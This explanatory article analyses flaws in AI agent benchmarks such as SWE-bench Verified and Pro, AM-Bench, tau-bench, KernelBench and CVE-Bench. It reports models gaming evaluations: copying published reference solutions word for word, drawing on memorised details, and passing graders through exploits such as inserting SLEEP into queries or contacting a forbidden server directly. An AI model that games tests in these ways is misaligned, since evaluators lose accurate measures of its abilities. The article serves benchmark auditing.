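This comes to 16.4% if none of the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably are flawed, and 20% if 5% of them are. It reaches 59.4% only if they are flawed as often as the tasks o3 struggled with, which is implausible for flaws that make good work fail. The 59.4% is also not comparable with the 68.3% from 2024, which came from a random sample of the original benchmark, where one reviewer's objection was enough to flag a task.

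Aggarwal and Hu estimated a rate for all 500 tasks. They gave two language models from different companies each task's issue and tests, but not the reference solution, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks, or 23%. If those 117 include all of OpenAI's 82, u is about 10%.

Their results also show the effect of selecting tasks by failure. They looked at the 30 best published sets of results on the benchmark. The two models flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of these agents solved, and 85% of the tasks that none of them solved. An auditor could therefore get almost any figure between 5% and 85% by choosing easier or harder tasks. The share also rose with the developers' 2024 estimates of how long a fix would take, from 13% for fixes under 15 minutes to 25% for those up to an hour and 58% for longer ones. Long tasks had been strictly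 screened, but those that remained were still the most likely to have unfair tests.

Language models can misread a task, as engineers can, so Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flagged tasks by running code. They had a model loosen the disputed requirements in the flagged tasks' tests, then retested 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. In pylint-4661, for example, the user asks pylint to keep its data under `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the directory for cached files. All 30 agents had failed this task, and all of them passed the loosened test.

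However, loosening any test lets more patches through, including bad ones. When the researchers had the model loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected fixed only part of the problem. The loosened pylint test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location that nothing in the issue supports. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong. The gap between 61% and 29% is still good evidence that the original tests rejected many correct patches.

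### Why neither review could count false positives

A low-coverage test makes a task easier to pass. If o3's incomplete fixes for such a task passed every time, the task counted as solved and the 2026 reviewers never saw it. Finding incorrect solutions that passed requires reviewing the passes, since reviewing failures can only reveal correct solutions that were rejected.

The 2024 screening covered both easy and hard tasks, but its rating scale measured only whether the tests might reject valid solutions. Developers who thought the tests were too easy to pass could report this only as an additional problem. Removing tasks for the first kind of error but not the second could leave a benchmark whose scores are too high. The 16.4% does not include tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

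METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked project maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic grader. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and the maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many of the models' patches. Their standard is stricter than resolving the issue because it includes style and upkeep, so a rejected patch is not always a false positive. Studies that add further tests to SWE-bench measure wrong behaviour more directly.

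### How memorised solutions interact with flawed tasks

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed 38% of them, which added 6.2 points to its score. According to Latent Space, this result led OpenAI's team to read the model's reasoning, where they found requirements that nobody had given it.

The published example is django-14725, whose tests require the parameter `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a framework for building websites, added the parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It identified the code it was given as a development version of 4.1, concluded that the parameter might not exist yet, and decided to add it. Its reasoning continues, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

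Contamination can help on any task, but it matters most on flawed ones. A strong agent will usually pass a sound task whether or not its training data included the solution. On a task like django-14725, the prompt leaves out a detail the agent needs, and a model that has memorized the finished software can supply it. Once agents solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining differences in score come from the flawed ones, so those differences partly reflect what was in each model's training data. Glaese says at this stage the benchmark starts to measure how well agents guess the name of a function.

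OpenAI traces GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` to Django's release notes, which are separate from SWE-bench. Anyone training a model on public text about programming is likely to include these notes, so the problem is hard to prevent. Benchmark authors often add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it, but Glaese points out that the original repositories on GitHub have no such string.

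Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent could also guess missing details or infer them from the rest of the repository. They suggest asking models for these details with and without access to the repository, and comparing models released at different times. OpenAI has published GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks, so it is unclear how many of the others the model solved from memory.

OpenAI also tested for contamination more broadly. It gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, reference solution and tests for each task, and had it question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit details that the model could only have learned in training. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself in the strongest cases. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strongest cases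 that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, but OpenAI does not say how many tasks were affected.

The published examples vary in strength. In the clearest one, Gemini received only the identifier django-11099 and returned details of the issue and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames. Claude quoted several lines of code and a comment from astropy-13236 word for word, but the human fix deleted those lines, so an agent working on the task would already have them in the code it was given.

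In django-11451, a login function makes an unnecessary database query if the username is missing. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2, given a hint about this task, produced the exact reference solution. The model wrote the same two new lines, but it put them before the code that looks for the username under another name, and the reference solution puts them after that code. The model's placement would prevent some valid logins. Remembering a solution is therefore not always enough to pass the tests, although remembering a single name can be enough in some cases.

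OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Other companies kept reporting them, and scores soon rose above 83.6%. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. That score means Mythos Preview failed about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. It may have memorized the missing details in training or been better at guessing them, or the reviewers may have been too harsh on some tasks.

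Anthropic argues that memory does not explain the gain. *Section 6*, a summary of the company's report on the model, says the results held up after Anthropic removed tasks with signs of memorisation, however strict the cut-off. According to a companion page, a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorised, based on copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer might produce. Anthropic then dropped the suspect tasks for every model in the comparison. This method should catch a patch copied from the reference solution, but it could easily miss one like GPT-5.2's patch for django-14725, where the model may need to remember only the name of a parameter and can write the rest itself.

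## The review of SWE-bench Pro

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, calling it "not perfect" but less contaminated. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and found similar flaws, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A broken task is, roughly, one with flaws serious enough to make a pass or a fail misleading. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

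### Longer tasks with longer prompts

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, built SWE-bench Pro to be harder and more realistic than earlier benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changing only one or two lines. The new benchmark leaves out such small fixes, and its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including private software from startups. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

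OpenAI had removed unclear tasks from SWE-bench. Scale tried to repair such tasks instead, because real developers also have to work with unclear requests, according to Scale Labs' public page for the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*. For each task, Scale's writers produced a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, an interface that names the functions and classes the tests call.

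One task comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book. The problem statement asks for Google Books as a fallback source of book information. The requirements add details that an agent could not have fully guessed from the problem statement. A function called `stage_from_google_books` must fetch the data, and the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match.

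Deng and colleagues intended the problem statement to be enough by itself, but their experiment suggests it is not. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full prompt and 8.4% with only the problem statement. They attribute the drop to tests that accept a narrow set of solutions. Some of the drop may also occur because a list of requirements helps an agent plan its work. Either way, most of GPT-5's passes depended on the added text, so an omission or mistake in it could easily turn a pass into a fail.

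Scale's reviewers also checked the tests and dropped those that were irrelevant to the task description or too broad. Deng and colleagues do not describe checking for tests that covered too little.

### Two reviews of the same 286 tasks

OpenAI first used an automated filter to examine each task's prompt and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks (39%), which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways.

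In the first review, investigator agents based on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, worked inside each task's repository, where they could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study failed attempts. The surrounding code can settle a question that the prompt leaves open. For example, if every similar function in a project returns an empty list when it finds nothing, a test may fairly require the new function to do the same. The agents made several independent passes over each task, and then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

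In the second review, five experienced software engineers examined each task, for a total of 1,430 individual reviews. They formed an opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the filter's analysis and the recorded runs, and then chose a label and a severity rating. OpenAI sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of 30% lies between the results of the two reviews.

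The two reviews are not fully independent, because they covered the same preselected tasks and the engineers saw the filter's analysis before they settled on a label. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that each started from all 731 tasks.

### What the reviewers found and where they disagreed

OpenAI sorted the flaws into the four categories introduced earlier. Examples of each are easy to find in SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI and Reflection AI's revision of the benchmark, gives some of these examples.

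- **Overly strict tests:** A test may demand the exact wording of an error message. Scale's writers were supposed to copy any such wording into the requirements, so a correct patch fails where they missed one.
- **Underspecified prompts:** A task from vuls, a security scanner, asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents used the name of its folder, as the prompt told them to, and reported `Sample.app`. The test expects `Sample`, because the reference solution removes the ending.
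- **Low-coverage tests:** A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, asks for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong. A cache that never stores or finds anything would pass.
- **Misleading prompts:** In another Open Library task, the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

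The engineers' labels for the kind of flaw overlapped with the agents' labels in 74% of cases. The Decoder presents this as the rate at which the two sides agreed, but it doesn't measure whether they agreed that a task was broken. Some disagreement about the kind of flaw is inevitable. The vuls test, for example, could equally be labeled overly strict.

The two sides seem to have agreed more on whether the tasks were broken at all. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This is hard to interpret because 37 of the 286 tasks are missing from the engineers' total. OpenAI may have excluded flaws that the engineers rated as minor, or "flagged" may refer only to the 200 tasks from the first review.

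The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which make a task too easy to pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents chose it for about 30 (4.1%). If each broken task has one main problem, the engineers found about 180 tasks that reject valid work (25%) and the agents found about 170 (23%). The reviews therefore nearly agree on that number, and low-coverage tests account for about 39 of the 49 extra tasks in the engineers' total.

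OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and missed some overlapping problems. They may have missed them because noticing a missing test requires imagining an incomplete solution that perhaps nobody has submitted.

### The 445 tasks that passed the filter

OpenAI did not review the other 445 tasks in depth and counted all of them as sound in its percentages. If 5% of them are also broken, the agents' figure rises from 27.4% to 30.4% and the engineers' from 34.1% to 37.1%. If 10% are, the figures rise to 33.4% and 40.2%. The published figures are therefore minimums if the reviewers were right about the tasks they called broken. The filter probably missed tasks with low-coverage tests most often, because it relied partly on traces of failure and agents tend to pass such tasks.

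Scale's revision suggests how much a filter can miss. Dan and colleagues ran two automated audits that together flagged 200 tasks. When reviewers then checked the whole benchmark, they added unstated requirements to the prompts of another 94 tasks, most of which neither audit had flagged. Many of these additions are short, such as an exact value or the order of a list, so some of the omissions would not have made a good agent fail.

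Aggarwal and Hu had their two language models judge all 731 tasks rather than a filtered subset. Both models rated the tests too strict in 258 tasks (35%), well above the 170 to 180 implied by OpenAI's reviews. Aggarwal and Hu's standard is easier to meet, because a task counts if its tests reject even one reasonable fix. In 143 of the 258 tasks, the tests merely require one particular result, such as a specific message, when several would be acceptable. The other 115 tasks (16% of the benchmark) have tests that depend on how the code is written.

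The models' error rate on SWE-bench Pro is only partly known. Of 45 tasks that other researchers had already repaired for overly strict tests, the models caught 35, or 78%. There is no comparable set of tasks known to be sound, so the share f of sound tasks that they wrongly flag is uncertain. The true share of overly strict tasks would be

(0.353 − f) / (0.778 − f).

This gives about 42% if f is 4%, as it was on SWE-bench Verified, and about 32% if f is 15%. The calculation assumes that the models catch ordinary cases as reliably as the 45 known ones, which were probably clearer than most.

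### How a model could score 80.3%

OpenAI reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score above 70% means that the model passed some of the broken ones.

Part of this rise came from changes in the test conditions. Deng and colleagues obtained the 23.3% with GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. At the high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% after Scale loosened them. The 80.3% is also well above the top score on Scale's own leaderboard, 61.5% in October 2026, although the leaderboard lacks many of the newest models.

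The 80.3% score still needs an explanation. A model with that score failed about 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all of those tasks were broken, the model passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents called broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken.

Low-coverage tests explain a large part of this, because they make a broken task easier to pass than a sound one. Without the 30 low-coverage tasks, the agents' review has 170 broken tasks, and the model must have passed at least 26 of them. The same calculation for the engineers' review gives at least 36 of 180. A model that solved every sound and low-coverage task but no others would score about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers', only a few points below 80.3%.

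These minimums assume that the model passed every sound task. If it failed 10% of them, it must have passed 79 of the 170 tasks, or 84 of the 180, nearly half in both cases.

Agents may have passed some of these tasks by guessing correctly what the tests require. OpenAI says overly strict tests reject "many" correct solutions, so others may still pass. Agents and human programmers also tend to make the same choices. Aggarwal and Hu describe four SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests require details such as an exact error message or the order of a list. The issues don't specify these details, but nearly all the leading agents passed. In Scale's revision, Dan and colleagues found that every agent had failed 18 of 27 tasks before their instructions were repaired, so at least one agent had passed each of the other nine. Guessing could account for a pass rate of 15% or 20% on tasks whose tests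 reject valid work, but a rate of nearly one half would be harder to explain this way.

Models could also pass some tasks by remembering parts of the solutions. In February, OpenAI's contamination test found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution. Memory could still have helped, since remembering a single name can be enough to pass a task, as with the parameter `edit_only` in SWE-bench Verified.

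A model may also find the published fix while working on a task. A copied fix passes even the strictest test because it contains every detail the test requires. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the source, the model still passed only 237 of them. The 114 lost passes outnumber either the 56 or the 105 that need explaining, although some of those 114 tasks were presumably sound. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of programming agents in mid-June because of such copying.

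Some high scores did not depend on copying. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, describes repeat tests with safeguards against copying. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's own agent program, below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in a simpler program, slightly above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

OpenAI does not say which model scored 80.3% or under what conditions, so nobody can divide the surplus passes exactly between these causes. Low-coverage tests and some conventional guesses would be enough to explain the surplus if the model solved almost all the sound tasks. If it made ordinary mistakes on those tasks, copying or memory probably contributed as well.

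### Independent audits

An independent auditor had warned against SWE-bench Pro on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended it. The auditor had checked 100 random tasks with help from the model Claude, and found that the most common fault was lenient tests, which in many cases barely checked the required behaviour.

One example in the review comes from NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The auditor suspects that Scale collected any code change that altered a test file, even if an old test was edited only to keep it running.

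The reviewers also found a test that requires a wrong answer. A flipt task adds an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. The original programmers mistakenly made it behave like the opposite operator and corrected it later, but the test dates from before the correction. For the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, the test expects "false", so an agent that follows the requirements fails.

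The post also criticizes "requirements inflation", where Scale's added requirements include details of the reference solution that no test checks. This is closely related to lenient testing, because an agent can ignore an untested requirement and still pass. Adding more of these requirements makes the same tests look more lenient.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern, with far more tasks whose tests reject valid work than tasks whose tests accept incomplete work. This is unlikely to be due to chance. If the engineers' figures held for the whole benchmark, a random sample of 100 tasks would contain about 25 whose tests reject valid work and 9 whose tests accept incomplete work, and it would rarely contain more of the latter.

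The choice of tasks is a better explanation. A random sample includes tasks that every agent passes, while OpenAI's reviewers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. The definitions probably differ too. An auditor who compares each requirement with the tests will find many requirements that the tests don't check, but a missing check changes a score only if an agent submits work that fails that requirement. Both findings can therefore be true, with lenient tests in more tasks and unfair tests causing more wrong grades.

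A reader who commented under the post said they had audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. This claim carries less weight than the other audits because it comes only from the commenter, who did not describe a method there. "Unsolvable" also leaves out low-coverage tests, so the range is best compared with the 23% to 25% of tasks whose tests reject valid work in OpenAI's reviews, not the overall 30%. The top of the commenter's range matches this well, and the bottom could reflect a stricter standard, since a task may still be solvable even if its tests reject many correct solutions.

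Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured how often SWE-bench Pro grades patches wrongly. VentureBeat reports that the company ran 30 random tasks from the benchmark three times each with ten different model set-ups, then had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's graders had rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. If the 24% is a share of all correct patches, an agent that solved every task would score about 76%, close to the limit of 75% to 77% calculated from OpenAI's reviews.

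Datacurve's results also suggest that unfair rejection is the more frequent error in practice. But 900 attempts at only 30 tasks are weaker evidence than 900 attempts at different tasks, because one bad test can produce 30 wrong grades. The company also had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-bench Pro, and reported error rates of only 1.1% and 0.3% for its own benchmark.

### Scale AI's response

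Scale acknowledged from the start that the original tests may reject correct solutions. Deng and colleagues list the reliance on those tests as a limitation and would have preferred graders that could recognise any valid solution. The LessWrong commenter says they reported their findings to the benchmark's repository and got no answer. In late October 2026, Scale Labs still described the original benchmark without mentioning OpenAI's audit.

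Dan and colleagues published a revision that month, which is the closest thing to a reply. They cite OpenAI's estimate without disputing it, and say that a growing share of agents' remaining failures comes from problems in the tasks. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so they changed or removed 66% of them.

Only 190 of the 480 repaired tasks (26% of the benchmark) had a main problem of the kind OpenAI counted: unstated requirements, contradictions between prompt and tests, or inadequate tests. That is close to the 200 tasks in the first of OpenAI's reviews, though the comparison is rough because Dan and colleagues count each task only once, under its main repair. In another 247 tasks, the main problem was in the grading software or the environment, and most of these repairs only changed grading files, for example by running the relevant tests instead of a project's whole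 test suite. Of the rest, 22 tasks had prompts that gave away too much of the solution, and 21 had miscellaneous changes.

| Review of the 731 public tasks | Tasks examined closely | Reject valid work | Accept incomplete work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 | about 170 (23%) | about 30 (4.1%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | 286 | about 180 (25%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
| Dan and colleagues, excluding grading software and environment | 731 | 156 (21%) | 34 (4.7%) |
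| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 | 258 (35%) | not examined |

The similar totals are reassuring because the two companies had different interests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's programming agent, using the model GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on this benchmark in Artificial Analysis's ranking, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the benchmark was retired, while Scale had a reason to play down the flaws in its own product.

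The companies disagree about what to do next. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for testing models, because it says code written for human collaboration rarely yields clean tasks. Dan and colleagues argue that existing tasks can be repaired. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags on 200 tasks. That is about two hours per task, probably much less than it would take to write a task of this length from scratch.

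When repairing tasks, the engineers did not loosen a test to match a prompt, and they usually discarded a task if the test itself was at fault. When they rewrote a prompt, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. This is a good safeguard against the curse of knowledge, because the second engineer does not know the answer and so cannot read it into the prompt. It does not address memorised solutions, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models they tested.

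## Controlled experiments on prompts and graders

Careful reviewers can disagree about how much an agent should infer from a prompt or how strict a test should be. Experiments avoid part of this disagreement because researchers can change one part of a task, keep the rest the same and measure the effect on the score. Some researchers have removed information from the prompts of tasks that agents can usually do. Others have submitted work they knew was wrong to see whether graders would pass it.

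### Removing information from the prompt

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a directory, from the benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. They wrote a complete prompt for each task and then six weaker versions, which gave 288 weakened tasks. Each weaker version blurs or leaves out one kind of information: the goal (what to produce), the context (which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do).

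The weakened prompts are underspecified on purpose, but the grader enforces the complete specification in every version. In one task, the agent passes only if it submits the number of lines in a file. The complete prompt includes this instruction. The version with an ambiguous goal replaces it with a request for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal contains the file's location and some restrictions, but no instruction about what to do with the file.

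Huang and colleagues tested five models in four agent programs (the software that passes a model its context and runs its tools). With three attempts at each version, this came to 20,160 runs. The grader checked completion (producing the right result and taking the required steps) and compliance (breaking none of the constraints). A run succeeds only if it meets both criteria. The last two columns of the table concern questions to the user and are explained in the next subsection.

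| Prompt | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs that asked the user | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
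| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the prompt lacked a clear goal or context. When it lacked clear constraints, they finished about as often as before but broke rules. Each of these flaws lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks, so a few badly worded prompts cannot explain the drop.

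Average success over the six weakened versions was 19.7%, about a quarter of the rate with complete prompts. Deng and colleagues found a similar drop on SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5 kept about a third of its passes when the added requirements were removed. If a fifth of a benchmark's tasks had gaps like those in AM-Bench, an average agent's score would fall from 76.5% to about 65%. Many accidental omissions are smaller than these deliberate ones, so the usual loss per flawed task is probably smaller too.

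The gaps also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success with complete prompts. With weakened prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash came first at 24.8%, while Sol came fourth at 17.0% and Luna came last at 13.6%. If a fifth of the tasks had such gaps, the 11-point difference between Flash and Luna would shift their relative overall scores by about 2 points, which could easily reverse a close ranking.

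Passes were harder to repeat when the goal was missing. With complete prompts, 85.0% of combinations of model, agent program and task passed at least once in three runs, and 67.0% passed all three. With the goal missing, 23.8% passed at least once and 3.4% passed all three. A lower pass rate makes repeats rarer, but chance alone does not explain these results. If every run had the same independent 12.5% chance of success, 33% of combinations would pass at least once and only 0.2% would pass all three. Some missing goals must therefore be easier to guess than others.

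The 0% success rate for missing constraints needs a different explanation. In a scheduling task, the complete prompt forbids opening protected profiles and validation material. The weakened prompt drops this rule and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The validation tool's description also no longer warns that the tool exposes credentials. An agent that follows the prompt's advice fails. The prompt is misleading as well as underspecified, which helps explain why none of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints succeeded. The result is better evidence of how readily agents follow a bad suggestion than of whether they would break an unstated rule unprompted.

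The completion check is also strict in places. In one run with ambiguous constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol's output passed the output checks, but the run failed because the model had not listed the available tools and had opened a preview dashboard. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the output was worse. Some of the failures in the table may therefore be false negatives.

### Asking for what is missing

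Agents in AM-Bench could ask the user for information, but nobody replied. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated what replies would have achieved. They had GPT-5.5 search the recorded runs for requests and checked its labels themselves. They then replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and agent program on the complete prompt:

estimate = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

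C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, J is the run's actual result, and F is the average with the complete prompt.

The estimated gain was largest for missing goals, where success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, and was less than 10 percentage points everywhere else. These estimates may be too high because the method assumes that one question recovers everything the prompt left out. It also does not account for any rule the agent broke before asking.

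Agents rarely asked for the missing information, so most of the loss remained. Even with no stated goal, they asked for nothing in more than two thirds of runs. Questions reached 37% of the failures that complete information would probably have prevented when the goal was missing, but only 4.2% when constraints were missing. An agent can see that it has no goal but has little reason to ask about a rule it does not suspect, which would explain the difference.

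How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the agent program. NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with weakened prompts, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three. Its actual success rate was 2.3 points below Codex's, but its estimated rate if questions had been answered was 6.4 points above Codex's. A benchmark that never answers questions can therefore rank a program that asks sensible questions below one that guesses.

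### Whether coping with ambiguity belongs in the score

Real requests are often vague, so one could argue that a benchmark should include vague prompts. Scale AI gave a version of this argument when it kept unclear tasks in SWE-bench Pro and rewrote their prompts. AM-Bench supports part of the argument by showing that models differ in how well they handle gaps in a prompt, and that scores on complete prompts do not predict which models handle them best. Someone choosing an agent for everyday work would want to know how well it handles these gaps.

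But an underspecified task measures this skill only if a skilled agent could get the missing information. Sometimes the agent can find it by looking. In a sales-report task from AM-Bench, the weakened prompts do not say which source is authoritative, but one of the tools is still called `task_read_primary_data`. It is fair to expect a good agent to find such clues, as well as the conventions in a project's existing code. Agents used about 69% more tokens when the context was ambiguous than with complete prompts, which suggests they searched more.

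An agent sometimes has to ask the user what they want. In the line-counting task, the agent can't tell from the input file that the user wants a line count, but the user could say so in a few words. To test whether agents ask when they should, a benchmark needs either someone to reply or a grader that gives credit for a good question. SWE-bench has neither, so an agent that stops to ask scores zero, the same as one that submits a broken patch.

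Some requirements exist only in the hidden tests, such as the function name `get_annotation` in pylint-4551. An agent could not find that name by looking through the code, and asking the user would not help much, because a user who wants type hints in a diagram has no reason to care what the helper function is called. The ambiguity of real work therefore does not justify this kind of test.

Whether a task is fair can depend on the test conditions. A maintainer could have mentioned the two missing issues in sympy-18199 if asked, so the task might be a fair test of clarification if the agent can question a simulated maintainer, but it is unfair otherwise.

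AM-Bench does not directly measure the ability to cope with ambiguity either. An agent that is told to pick a suitable summary and writes a clear paragraph about the file has arguably coped well, but it fails because the grader accepts only a number. A grader that measured this ability would have to accept every reasonable interpretation. However, unlike an ordinary benchmark, AM-Bench reports separate results for complete and weakened versions of the same task.

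### Submitting work that should fail

In experiments on graders, researchers know in advance what the verdict should be, so they don't have to decide what an agent could infer. Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

The airline figure is so high because 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, in some tasks, searches the agent's reply for a required piece of text. When the agent should refuse, the correct database is the unchanged original, and no text is required. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks without reading the request.

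An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the same tasks, less than the 38% scored by the agent that did nothing. The GPT-4o agent must have made a wrong change to the database in some of the impossible tasks, because it would have scored at least 38% if it had left the database correct in all of them. Its lower score is therefore not evidence that its passes were undeserved. An agent is sure to pass every impossible task only if it leaves the database alone, so this flaw can raise a score by at most 38 percentage points. A working agent gains only from impossible tasks where it did nothing for the wrong reason, such as misunderstanding the request.

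Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that puts the entire database in its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because in a few tasks the grader only checks whether the reply contains a short piece of text.

WebArena, the benchmark for browser agents, has similar weaknesses. Some of its graders accept a reply that contains the right text among irrelevant material. For tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", the model acting as judge accepts an empty reply. The judge can also miss plain errors, as in a task that asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such problems raise WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

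They also found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not properly isolate its tests from the agent, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work.

KernelBench's grader runs each kernel (a program for a graphics processor) on random inputs and compares the output with a trusted version's. The grader varies the input's values but not its shape or memory layout, so a kernel that works for only one shape can pass.

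Zhu and colleagues sampled three kernels for each task in KernelBench's first level. They asked the model o3-mini to look for faults and write tests that would expose them, then checked these tests by hand. They ran the tests on a large collection of kernels that Lange and colleagues had generated with an AI system, and found that the original grader had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

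For some KernelBench tasks, even testing with many random inputs cannot distinguish a real solution from a trivial one. In one task, the program must compute the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into shares that add up to 1. The mean of those shares is always 1/n, so a program can return 1/n without reading the numbers and still be correct. Because this shortcut is mathematically valid, more tests would not help, and the task itself needs to change.

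The agents that did nothing or copied out the database are artificial, so they show that undeserved passes are possible but not how often ordinary agents receive them. The KernelBench figure is based on kernels that an AI system wrote as serious attempts, so it does measure how often undeserved passes occur, though only for that system's kernels. A different model might make fewer mistakes of the kind that the original grader missed.

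Graders can also fail correct work when the websites they rely on change. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of which use live websites. Its grader finds information by position or label in a page's code, and website changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, a leading open-source agent, by 28 points in that section.

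### Repairing CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues describe a repaired version of only one benchmark, CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known security holes. In one type of attack, the agent guesses at information in a database and sends a command that makes the database pause if the guess is right, so a slow response confirms the guess. The original grader searched the database's log for `SLEEP`, the command that causes the pause. The word can appear in the log even if the database never executed the command, so an agent could pass by adding it anywhere in a query. This flaw raised measured success by 32.5 points.

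In another type of attack, the agent must trick the website into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked whether anything had contacted that server, but the agent was on the same network and could contact it directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents passed this check in every trial run. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10 points. The overall correction was 33 points, so the effects do not simply add up. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

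A task that every agent passes can therefore be as suspicious as one that every agent fails, which was the warning sign in the power-systems benchmark.

The repair applies only to CVE-Bench. The figures for τ-bench, WebArena, KernelBench and OSWorld describe the versions that Zhu and colleagues examined and may not apply to later ones.

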